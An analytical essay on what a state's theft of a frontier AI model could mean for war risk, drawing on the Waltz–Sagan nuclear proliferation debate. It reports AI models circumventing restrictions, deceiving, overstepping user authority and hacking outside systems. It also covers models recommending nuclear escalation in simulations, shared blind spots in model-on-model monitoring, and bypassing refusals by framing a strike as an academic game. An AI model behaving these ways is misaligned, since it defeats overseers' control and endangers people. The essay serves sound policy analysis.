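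A country can retaliate with the nuclear warheads that survive an attack, and fear of that retaliation deters attackers. A surviving AI model can help with cyberattacks, but their effects are much less certain. To deter an attack on a data center, China, Russia and North Korea would have to rely mainly on the forces they already have, including nuclear weapons. Mueller points out that such forces do less to deter small or ambiguous attacks. But losing a data center would not leave a nuclear-armed country defenseless, so its leaders should feel less pressure to use a vulnerable AI model before they lose it than to use a vulnerable nuclear arsenal.

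Experts disagree about whether AI programs should be built to survive an attack. Mazarr criticizes the idea of keeping the peace by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. He argues that the Cold War rivals avoided direct war because neither could get away with a first strike, so each country's AI infrastructure should be hard to attack. Mueller notes that leaving infrastructure vulnerable could reassure a rival, and that a government cannot maximize both reassurance and protection. He adds that most protective measures add little to a country's ability to attack.

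That might not satisfy a country whose model had just been stolen. If the thief began moving its data centers underground, the victim would probably conclude that the thief meant to keep using the model. Construction would take months or years, so officials who favored a strike could argue for attacking before it was finished.

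## Would the agency run the model safely?

An agency that had stolen a model would want to run it carefully, because an accident could expose the theft or provoke a country it did not mean to fight. Waltz made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. He wrote that new nuclear states have "every incentive" to take good care of their weapons, and that every state so far had kept control of its weapons, even when they were crude. Sagan does not dispute the incentive, but he doubts that large organizations can reliably act on it.

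### Why some accidents are "normal"

Sagan builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) covered nuclear power plants, oil tankers, chemical works and similar technologies. Perrow argued that any system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, which leaves little slack for catching a mistake. Complexity lets small failures combine in unforeseen ways, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread before anyone understands what is happening. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so most of its problems can wait.

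By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents follow from the structure of the system. They may still be rare.

A frontier model is complex in this sense because even its developer cannot fully predict what it will do. How tightly coupled it is depends on how the agency uses it. An analyst who asks the model for a summary can read and question the answer before acting on it. If the agency has a hundred copies break into foreign networks day and night, nobody will review most of what they do until afterward.

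At that scale, even a rare fault is likely to occur soon. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 10,000 ends in a serious action nobody wanted, and that each of the hundred copies finishes ten tasks a day. The agency should then expect one such action every ten days on average, with a 95 percent chance of at least one within a month. A test of a few hundred tasks could easily miss a fault that rare.

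Sagan adds politics to Perrow's theory, as he did in an earlier book, *The Limits of Safety*. He is answering more optimistic researchers, who think organizations can prevent accidents by installing backups, learning from mistakes and training their members in a strict culture of safety. Some leaders may put safety first, while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. After an accident, leaders have a reason to blame the operator, because that clears them of responsibility and firing someone is usually cheaper than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting problems, and the organization could learn very little even from many near-accidents. A strong culture can make matters worse if it teaches people to protect the organization's reputation and ignore outsiders.

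### Near-accidents in the American arsenal

Three of Sagan's cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At the start of the crisis, the Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.

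Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously violated safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help. When this was investigated after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

On October 28 the North American Air Defense Command received word that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Its officers discovered the mistake only when no explosion occurred. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, and the control room mistook it for a real one.

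The military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents, and it repeated risky operations during its next nuclear alert, in October 1973. Malmstrom is the best evidence for Sagan's point about concealment. The other two cases fit Perrow's original theory better, because people followed their routines and the routines interacted badly.

A fourth case shows how a backup can cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. By the early 1960s the United States had a large radar at Thule, Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, SAC would not know whether communications had failed or the Soviets had destroyed the base. The air defense command therefore installed sensors at Thule that would report a nuclear explosion. SAC also wanted its own warning, so it kept a B-52 bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling overhead to watch the base. If the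 bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had gone off, the radar would have fallen silent and the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

Sagan found that nobody at SAC headquarters or the Pentagon had imagined such a crash. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission crashed on the sea ice near Thule. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium but did not cause a nuclear explosion. Civilians cancelled the airborne alert that year, but SAC still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

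Waltz can reply that none of this led to a war or an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan compares the superpowers to people who have crossed thin ice, whose success does not prove that the ice will hold for others. His cases are stronger evidence that military organizations hide and repeat dangerous mistakes than that such mistakes lead to war.

### What secrecy does to safety

Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more accidents than the United States did, partly because most of them have built their weapons in secret, as Israel and South Africa did, and India and Pakistan did until 1998. Secret programs are compartmentalized, so people learn only what their own jobs require, and few can see enough of the program to judge whether it is safe. There is also no public debate in which outsiders could challenge the bureaucrats and officers who run it. Sagan notes that even in India, a thoroughly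 democratic country, political leaders did not closely supervise the nuclear weapons complex.

An agency with a stolen model would have the same handicap. The officers who know which company the model came from might not tell the engineers who run it, so the engineers wouldn't know whose published safety research to read. A hacking team that saw the model exceed its orders might never hear that another team had seen the same thing a week earlier.

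Secrecy also keeps a nuclear program from testing its weapons at full scale. When South African engineers examined their country's first, untested device, they concluded that it could not meet the safety standards they were developing. Secrecy hardly limits AI testing, because an agency can test a model in a sealed room as often as it likes without any foreign government noticing. However, these tests may not resemble the networks the model will later be used on.

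Some of Sagan's other reasons concern people under pressure. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran its safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometers across China. He knew the risks, but he thought the weapons program needed a public success to protect it from political radicals. After Xi Jinping's purges, a Chinese commander with a stolen model might also be tempted to show results early.

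A leader who fears losing contact with the forces may also let subordinates act without orders. In the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorized officers to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear attack had hit Baghdad. That January, American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker outside Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments both asked Washington about it. An agency could give a model similar instructions, such as to attack certain networks if headquarters stopped responding. The model would then have to tell a broken connection from the start of a war, as SAC once did, perhaps with no officer to ask.

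### What the thief would be missing

Much of what keeps a model under control at its developer lies outside the weights. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, and it took actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Sometimes each step looked acceptable and only the whole sequence showed what the model was doing.

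OpenAI noticed because only some staff had access and the company was watching. It paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model tended to forget instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

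Someone who stole the weights before the pause would have the model without the repairs, though OpenAI was not writing about theft. Copying the weights would not copy the monitor, which is a separate system, and the new tests are probably on other computers. The thief also couldn't ask the engineers who built the model whether some odd behavior was a known fault.

The agency could build its own monitor, perhaps by setting a second copy of the stolen model to watch the first. But the two copies could fail in the same way, which is the weakness Sagan saw in backups. Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. Two independent monitors would together miss only 1 percent. But if both are copies of one model and share a blind spot covering 8 percent of dangerous actions, together they will miss at least that 8 percent. Developers also use models to watch models, but they have more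 kinds of model to choose from and know more about where each one fails.

An agency that retrained a stolen model could also create faults that the original developer had never seen. It would probably train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to get better at hacking. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

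Safety also depends on which model the state steals. Banerjee thought that a state would do best to steal a model its developer had not released, but a developer may withhold a model because it failed its tests.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what the user had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within its authority and a test of reporting its actions. If a hacking agency ran a model with these faults, the model might break into something its operators meant to leave alone, and they might not learn of it from the model's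 report.

OpenAI could wait, because it could keep training and release a better model later. A thief that had lost its access would have only the flawed copy. The head of the agency might also have to tell the country's ruler that the stolen model was unfit for use.

The commentator Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not make that decision. People making such a decision in a secret agency would face even less outside scrutiny.

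Developers have accidents too, and they do not always admit them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, reports that a model still in development at Meta reached the internet and hacked another organization's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured its setup. As at Thule, the accident came from a measure meant to make the system safer.

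Militaries are not alone in concealing what went wrong, but outsiders eventually learned of the OpenAI and Meta incidents. They might never learn that a state agency's stolen model had attacked the wrong network, because the victim might not know whom to tell and the agency would have strong reasons to stay quiet.

The agency would have a few advantages. Spies are used to suspecting deception, so they might fear that the developer had planted a trap in the weights and could first run the model on isolated computers. If the developer had already released the model, the agency could read its published test results. A Chinese agency could also get help from engineers who train strong models themselves, provided it told them about the theft, while North Korea's hackers would have far less help.

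### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Direct evidence of how a military weighs safety against speed comes mainly from the United States, which buys its models. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race and told the department to worry more about moving too slowly than about "the risks of imperfect alignment."

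The memorandum does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend, which is the natural reading in a document about AI. In a Pentagon document, it could also mean agreement among offices. Under either meaning, Hegseth wanted to proceed before alignment was complete.

He ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed "test and evaluation" among the blockers to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials are to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

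Hegseth repeated much of this in a speech at SpaceX. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own report of the speech, by Lopez, quotes him promising a wartime approach to "people and policies" that block progress. An engineer with doubts about a model might reasonably wonder whether this applied to them.

The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. Defense One points out that the strategy does not mention the AI ethics principles the department adopted in 2020. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that pressure to adopt AI quickly can make an institution less tolerant of in-depth evaluation. Both work at the department's National Defense University.

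Hegseth's plan to experiment continuously in the field and update systems based on what users find has some merit. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), says no theory lets testers predict how a machine-learning system will behave between the situations they tried, so testing has to continue after the system enters service. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its long-running model, but it began with limited access, watched closely and was ready to stop. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, gives three million people access to the leading models and has the CDAO report monthly on how fast projects deploy AI.

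The 30-day clock starts when the developer releases the model, which is also a safeguard that would be missing if the model were stolen. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, so it would not have entered service under the rule.

The strategy counts against one part of Sagan's argument, the idea that soldiers are reckless and civilians restrain them. Hegseth is a civilian, although he served as an infantry officer in the National Guard, and he was overriding safeguards in his own department. Nothing in the document shows that officers asked him to.

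The strategy fits the more general part of Sagan's theory better. He expects narrow measures, such as a monthly score for "deployment velocity", to displace the purpose behind them. The strategy also calls for measuring effects on missions, which could expose a model that works badly. But an unreliable model might improve both scores for a long time before it caused a rare and serious accident.

Sagan's condition also included checks and balances, and a civilian who can waive safety rules does not replace someone who can object. The strategy therefore shows why "civilian control" is weak shorthand for restraint.

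### What has happened to testing since

The department was reducing its independent testing before Hegseth signed the strategy. In May 2025 he ordered cuts at the office that oversees tests of new weapons. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, in Defense News, reports that the office's authorized civilian positions were to fall from 126 to 30, though staffing later partly recovered. The office had 173 programs to oversee in 2025, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they had taken on more programs, some outside their expertise, and that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching the troops with undocumented problems.

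In August 2026 members of Congress complained that the office had removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The office covers weapons of every kind, so these changes are stronger evidence about the department's attitude to outside scrutiny than about AI in particular.

The department's Responsible AI program, which is meant to make AI safe and trustworthy, has also struggled. A GAO report found that the CDAO had filled only three of ten authorized Responsible AI positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The same report found that the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including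 a toolkit for generative AI.

That lapse began before Hegseth took office, so it cannot have been his policy. It looks more like the ordinary neglect Sagan describes, in which safety tasks lose out to work with visible results. Some military offices wanted more guidance on safety than they were getting. Joint Staff officials told GAO that they had trouble coordinating their Responsible AI work, and Air Force officials had difficulty getting other parts of the department to share their practices.

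The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, Congress also set deadlines of June 2026 for creating a team to assess AI models, June 2027 for a standard framework and January 2028 for assessments of major AI systems. The last deadline falls almost two years after Hegseth's memorandum. If the department kept its models as current as he wants, it would have replaced many of them before their assessments were due.

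GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the department's 2022 plan treated safety as a way to speed up adoption. The plan's reasoning was that soldiers hesitate to use a system they do not trust, so showing them that it is reliable should get it into use sooner. Hegseth treats testing as a delay. Which view is right depends partly on whether officers refuse to use AI they distrust.

### Do officers trust AI?

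Paul Lushenko, an army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they could approve of AI-enhanced military technologies without trusting them. If that is common, an officer might have sound doubts about a model and still go along with using it.

An earlier study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider found more resistance. They surveyed and interviewed American personnel who direct airstrikes from the ground, and many preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, especially when friendly troops were in danger. Human pilots flew those drones remotely, so the preference was not about AI. But it suggests that soldiers are most careful with a new technology when its mistakes could kill their own side, a danger that operators of a stolen hacking model would seldom face.

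Chinese military writers disagree about how far to trust AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found Chinese defense experts worried about whether AI systems were trustworthy, whether the army had good enough data and whether it could test the systems properly. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds, which could require taking people out of some decisions.

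The Communist Party has its own reason for caution, because a model that exceeds its orders threatens the party's control of the armed forces. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made a similar promise about cyberattacks, which are a more likely use for a stolen model.

Writers in military journals are often researchers rather than commanders, and their doubts may not reach the people who would run the model. GAO could ask American officials what had gone wrong and publish the answers, but no outside auditor does that for the Ministry of State Security or the GRU. No public surveys appear to cover trust in AI among Chinese, Russian or North Korean military officers, or among intelligence officers, whose agencies are more likely to steal a model.

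## Would advice from the model correct the bias or reinforce it?

Unlike a warhead, a stolen frontier model could advise the general who controls it on whether to go to war. Its training data includes histories of failed occupations, so its answer might cover the harmful consequences of war that Sagan expects officers to leave out. But the general's staff would decide what to ask, what intelligence to supply and which answers to pass on.

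The biased officer in the earlier example compared military losses of 25 with an avoided loss of 60. If the model's advice persuaded the officer to add the full political and postwar burdens (P = 40), total losses would rise to 65 and the officer would decide against attacking, even while still overestimating the chance of war. The officer would have to accept a P of at least 35, which is close to the full 40. If the staff asked only whether the attack would succeed militarily, the model might return the same 25 and 60, which would look like independent support for attacking.

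Nobody appears to have tested whether a model's advice would correct or reinforce the bias of officers considering a preventive war. Researchers have studied what models recommend in invented crises and, separately, whether people follow advice from AI.

### What models recommend in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for invented countries. All five escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar results in 12 later models and found that better reasoning did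 not reduce the danger.

Newer models look more restrained when they answer one question at a time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios written by two experts in international relations. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and gave each model every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in total. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but threats were much more common. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Z.AI's GLM.

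That share also depended on which country was asking. Averaged across the models, it was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may reflect sound strategy, because some countries threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Still, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau might get more forceful advice from a stolen model than the model's developer would expect from tests with the United States in the same position.

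The same kind of model can behave very differently in a long contest. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the crises, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal.

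GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most. In games without a deadline, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Two of its games reached all-out nuclear war, but both times a rule that simulated accidents had made its action more severe than the one it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

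GPT-5.2 was also among the eight models in the benchmark, and it almost never recommended nuclear use there. A model has many more chances to use a weapon in a game than in a single question, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Payne's rules also favored aggression, because the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and territory decided the winner. The scoring did not include the problem of what the winner would do with a devastated region, which was Eisenhower's main objection to preventive war.

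An earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), found that models were much more cautious. They took more risks when he described a situation in terms of losses, but this usually meant moving from negotiating to matching the opponent. They chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions.

The reasons models give for their choices are the best evidence that a model might supply what officers leave out. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students had used in four exercises, including one on Taiwan. All six models mostly justified their choices on grounds of stability, coordination with others and reducing risk, with little mention of defeating an adversary. A staff officer who read those explanations would at least see allies and diplomacy mentioned. But all the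 models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, despite their cautious explanations.

### Do models favor preventive attack?

Most of these results concern escalation in a crisis that has already begun. There is much less evidence on whether a model would recommend attacking a rival simply because the rival is growing stronger.

The benchmark comes closest to testing advice on preventive war in its 25 scenarios about how strongly to act against another country's nuclear program. Every one of these prompts included a warning of a threat to the state's survival, yet all eight models chose a middle level of intervention most often. DeepSeek chose high intervention more often than any other model, in 9 percent of its answers, and Claude chose it in less than 1 percent. High intervention is a broad category, so those answers were not necessarily recommendations to attack.

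Payne tested shifting power directly, in scenarios where one state was rising and the other declining. He reports that in every one of these games, models argued for acting before the balance shifted. Their reasoning resembles General Twining's in 1953, but the wording of the prompts encouraged it. The rising state was told that this was its moment, and the declining state was told that looking weak would speed its decline. The reasoning also did not always lead to an attack. GPT-5.2 stayed fairly restrained in its three games of this type and lost them all.

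In another of his scenarios, about preemption, he told both sides that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn. In a different game, Claude began by pulling its forces back and noted that acting on flawed intelligence could set off the war it was trying to prevent. A good adviser would raise the same objection with an officer who was sure that war was coming.

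*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a situation closer to the one Sagan feared, in which only one of two rivals has nuclear weapons. After nine rounds of rising tension, the model advises the armed state on the last move. A nuclear launch wins the game, and the enemy cannot retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended the strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An agency in Beijing, Moscow or Pyongyang would probably not ask its questions in English, so tests in English may be a poor guide to the advice it would get. The game also leaves out part of the preventive motive, because the weaker side is not about to catch up.

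The simplest experiment, in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), had two copies of a model choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. A model did best by attacking a passive opponent and worst by being attacked while passive. Across four models, 65 percent of the 80 basic games ended in war, nearly always on the first move. The share fell to 42.5 percent when the models could exchange messages. When they were told exactly how many rounds there would be, every game ended in war.

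Neither side in this game grows stronger, so the game tests the fear of being struck first rather than preventive war. It still shows what can happen when a question leaves out P. The prompt did not describe an occupation, allies or voters, and most games ended in an immediate attack.

### How a staff could get the answer it wants

The easiest way to influence a model's answer is to disguise the question. Touchent found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Staff officers would not need to retrain a stolen model to get past that kind of refusal.

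Military planners could also control the options the model considers. They normally prepare several courses of action for a commander to choose from, and a model given only their list may not suggest anything else. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and 39 percent in the other areas. On arms control, every model that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation, which was not an option on the original list.

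A staff that disliked the first answer could ask again. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 percent of the benchmark's escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a strike in one run out of ten and each run is independent. A staff that asks 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one recommendation to strike, and it could show the commander only that one. A commander who asked for all 20 answers would see that most advised against a strike.

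The staff's files could bias the model even if no one intended it. Van Evera argued that officers exaggerate threats. If he is right and an agency gave a model years of their reports, the model would probably estimate a high chance of war, and the officers could then take its estimate as independent confirmation. Models can also agree too readily with the person asking. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it did this.

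Finally, the agency could retrain the model. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training that rewarded answers human raters liked, though he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. If he is right, an agency that retrained a stolen model to stop refusing hacking requests might also weaken the model's caution about war. He leaves open how far retraining can change these tendencies. An agency could also choose a different model. Jensen and colleagues worry that military users will treat the researchers' results as a guide to which models choose force most often.

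All these studies have limits as forecasts. No real cities or careers depended on the answers, and small changes to a prompt sometimes changed the result. The researchers also tested models that have since been surpassed, while a state would most want to steal the newest one.

### Would officers follow the advice?

Experiments on deference have used a much simpler task than deciding on a war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia, whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. The participants then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which might be wrong, and could change their answer in most rounds. People with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from an AI, at about 25 percent, compared with about 20 percent for those who knew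 least and 16 percent for those who knew most.

Those participants were members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The cadets were also more willing to change their answers when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been thoroughly tested.

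Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected the AI's correct answer in about 45 percent of trials. This matters more for Sagan's argument, because a model can correct a bias only if officers accept its advice when it contradicts their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

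An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and the participants could check its shape against a guide, but a general has no such guide to whether war with a rival is inevitable. Officers who have spent decades preparing for a particular war may also be harder to persuade than cadets.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to follow an AI that disagrees with them, and that authoritarian rulers are the least likely to do so. It argues that overconfident people who misjudge a new technology are a greater danger. It notes that nobody has linked the 2026 decision to attack Iran to AI advice, although all sides used AI to find targets.

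If leaders do ignore advice they dislike, a model's advice is unlikely to cause a war that nobody wanted. But it would not stop a war that leaders wanted, and advice that matched an officer's view could still help the officer win an argument with colleagues. The article is mainly about nuclear decisions, and an agency might rely more on a model when choosing networks to sabotage, because those decisions are frequent, technical and less likely to reach the ruler.

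Better technical advice would not remove the bias there. If the model correctly estimated a 15 percent chance of success, the biased officer in the earlier example would still favor sabotage and the careful leader would still refuse.

The organization's rules may matter more than any individual's trust in AI. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defense system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues also warn that even well-trained officers could make mistakes if standard procedures called for too much trust in an algorithm.

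Different rules could make a stolen model a useful critic. A ruler could give a copy to an office outside the agency and have the model look for flaws in the agency's plans, much as civilian outsiders once did for the US Air Force. Unlike the model, the people who reported its answers would have careers to protect.

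## What does the organizational view add to structural-realist optimism?

Structural realism gives good reasons to think that governments would avoid a major war over a stolen AI model. Sagan's view adds an explanation of how a government that wants to avoid one could still end up with a reckless plan, an exposed data center or a model that exceeds its orders. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) treats the two theories as complementary. Most governments behave sensibly most of the time, and organizational habits help explain the exceptions.

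### The optimistic case for a stolen model

Nobody appears to have argued at length that stealing model weights makes the world safer. Several writers have defended parts of that argument, and Waltz's reasoning about nuclear weapons supplies most of the rest.

One reason for structural-realist optimism is that theft narrows the gaps between great powers. Waltz expected great powers to counter each other's new weapons, usually by imitating them. He was not surprised that the Soviet Union built a bomb, only that Americans had hoped a plan for international control would dissuade it. Theft is a quick form of imitation, and a country that has the leader's model has less reason to fear that the leader will dominate it. Applying Waltz's point to theft is a reconstruction, though Katzke and Futerman's argument about racing supports a similar conclusion.

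A state that steals its rival's model also learns how strong the rival is. Waltz thought that many wars would not have happened if both sides had foreseen the outcome. He quoted the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote that the best way to prevent a fight would be for both sides to know exactly how strong each is, but that they can often learn this only by fighting. An agency that runs the leader's own model can measure what the model does without a fight. This argument is also a reconstruction from Waltz.

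The remaining part of the case for optimism is that leaders can see how destructive a war would be. China, Russia and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, so this holds whatever their leaders believe about AI. James Fearon argued much the same when he denied that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. This is the strongest part of the case because it does not depend on the stolen model. Whether AI could ever deter an attack as nuclear forces do is an open question.

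Waltz would probably expect a theft to change less than people fear. He observed that American relations with Britain, France, China and India changed little after each country tested a nuclear weapon. The National Interest's review of his debate with Sagan offers a counterexample. Soviet foreign policy hardened soon after the first Soviet test in 1949, and the reviewer has no doubt that the two were connected.

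In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes the most developed optimistic argument about AI itself, though she writes about how fast countries develop AGI, not about theft. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another because outsiders can't tell defense from preparation for attack. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. Moving through it quickly would leave less time for mistakes, provided governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and similar signs.

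Kreps also expects AGI to help leaders foresee the consequences of their decisions, such as the economic damage from sanctions or the risk that a proxy conflict will spread. Rival governments could each run simulations on their own systems, using common assumptions and formats, and might then roughly agree on where a crisis was heading.

Theft provides only half of the openness Kreps wants, because the thief learns exactly how good the leader's model is while the leader knows less than before about the thief. Kreps acknowledges that code is easy to copy and conceal, and that a country may lose out if it discloses its progress while its rival hides. An agency with a stolen model would almost certainly hide its progress.

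Secrecy also undermines the argument that shared capability makes everyone cautious. Shortly before the 1967 war, Israel apparently assembled two improvised nuclear weapons, while Egypt and American intelligence both believed it had none. Knopf points out that if the Arab armies had done better, they might have suffered retaliation from a deterrent they did not know existed. Similarly, a government can feel safer with a secret model even though the model can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

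Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the murky period will be short, but governments will have little time to build the common simulations that Kreps relies on.

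### What the two views predict

A structural realist would expect two states in similar positions to handle a stolen model in similar ways, whichever agency runs it. Sagan would expect the agency and the quality of civilian control to affect how each state handles it. The table applies both views to a case that neither Waltz nor Sagan wrote about.

| Question | Structural realism | Organizational view |
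|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | The agency that can best use it against the main rival | The agency that stole it, or the one with most influence over the ruler |
| Do they protect it? | Yes, as soon as a rival might attack | The weights, yes; the data centers, probably not until someone attacks |
| How do they test it? | As carefully as the cost of an accident justifies | As far as secrecy and deadlines allow |
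| Who argues for force? | Advisers of every kind, if the balance is shifting against the state | Officers more than diplomats or spies |

The most informative test would compare how two agencies of the same state handle the same stolen model. Russia could provide one if the GRU and the SVR, which serve the same ruler and face the same rivals, each stole a copy. If both services protected and tested their copies equally well, Sagan's view would add little. The two services' different hacking records give his view some support, although different orders could explain them.

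Other evidence fits both views. In Sagan's terms, the United Arab Emirates' decision to split up its AI campus looks like late learning, but a structural realist would call it a response to a threat.

Structural realists can fairly reply that their theory isn't meant to predict which office runs a program. Sagan quotes Waltz's 1986 remark that "international-political theory at times needs a theory of the state". Waltz compared states to firms in a market, which don't all have to be rational because those that do badly either copy the successful ones or fail. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan accepts that reasoning and adds that a nuclear state that fails does so by using its weapons.

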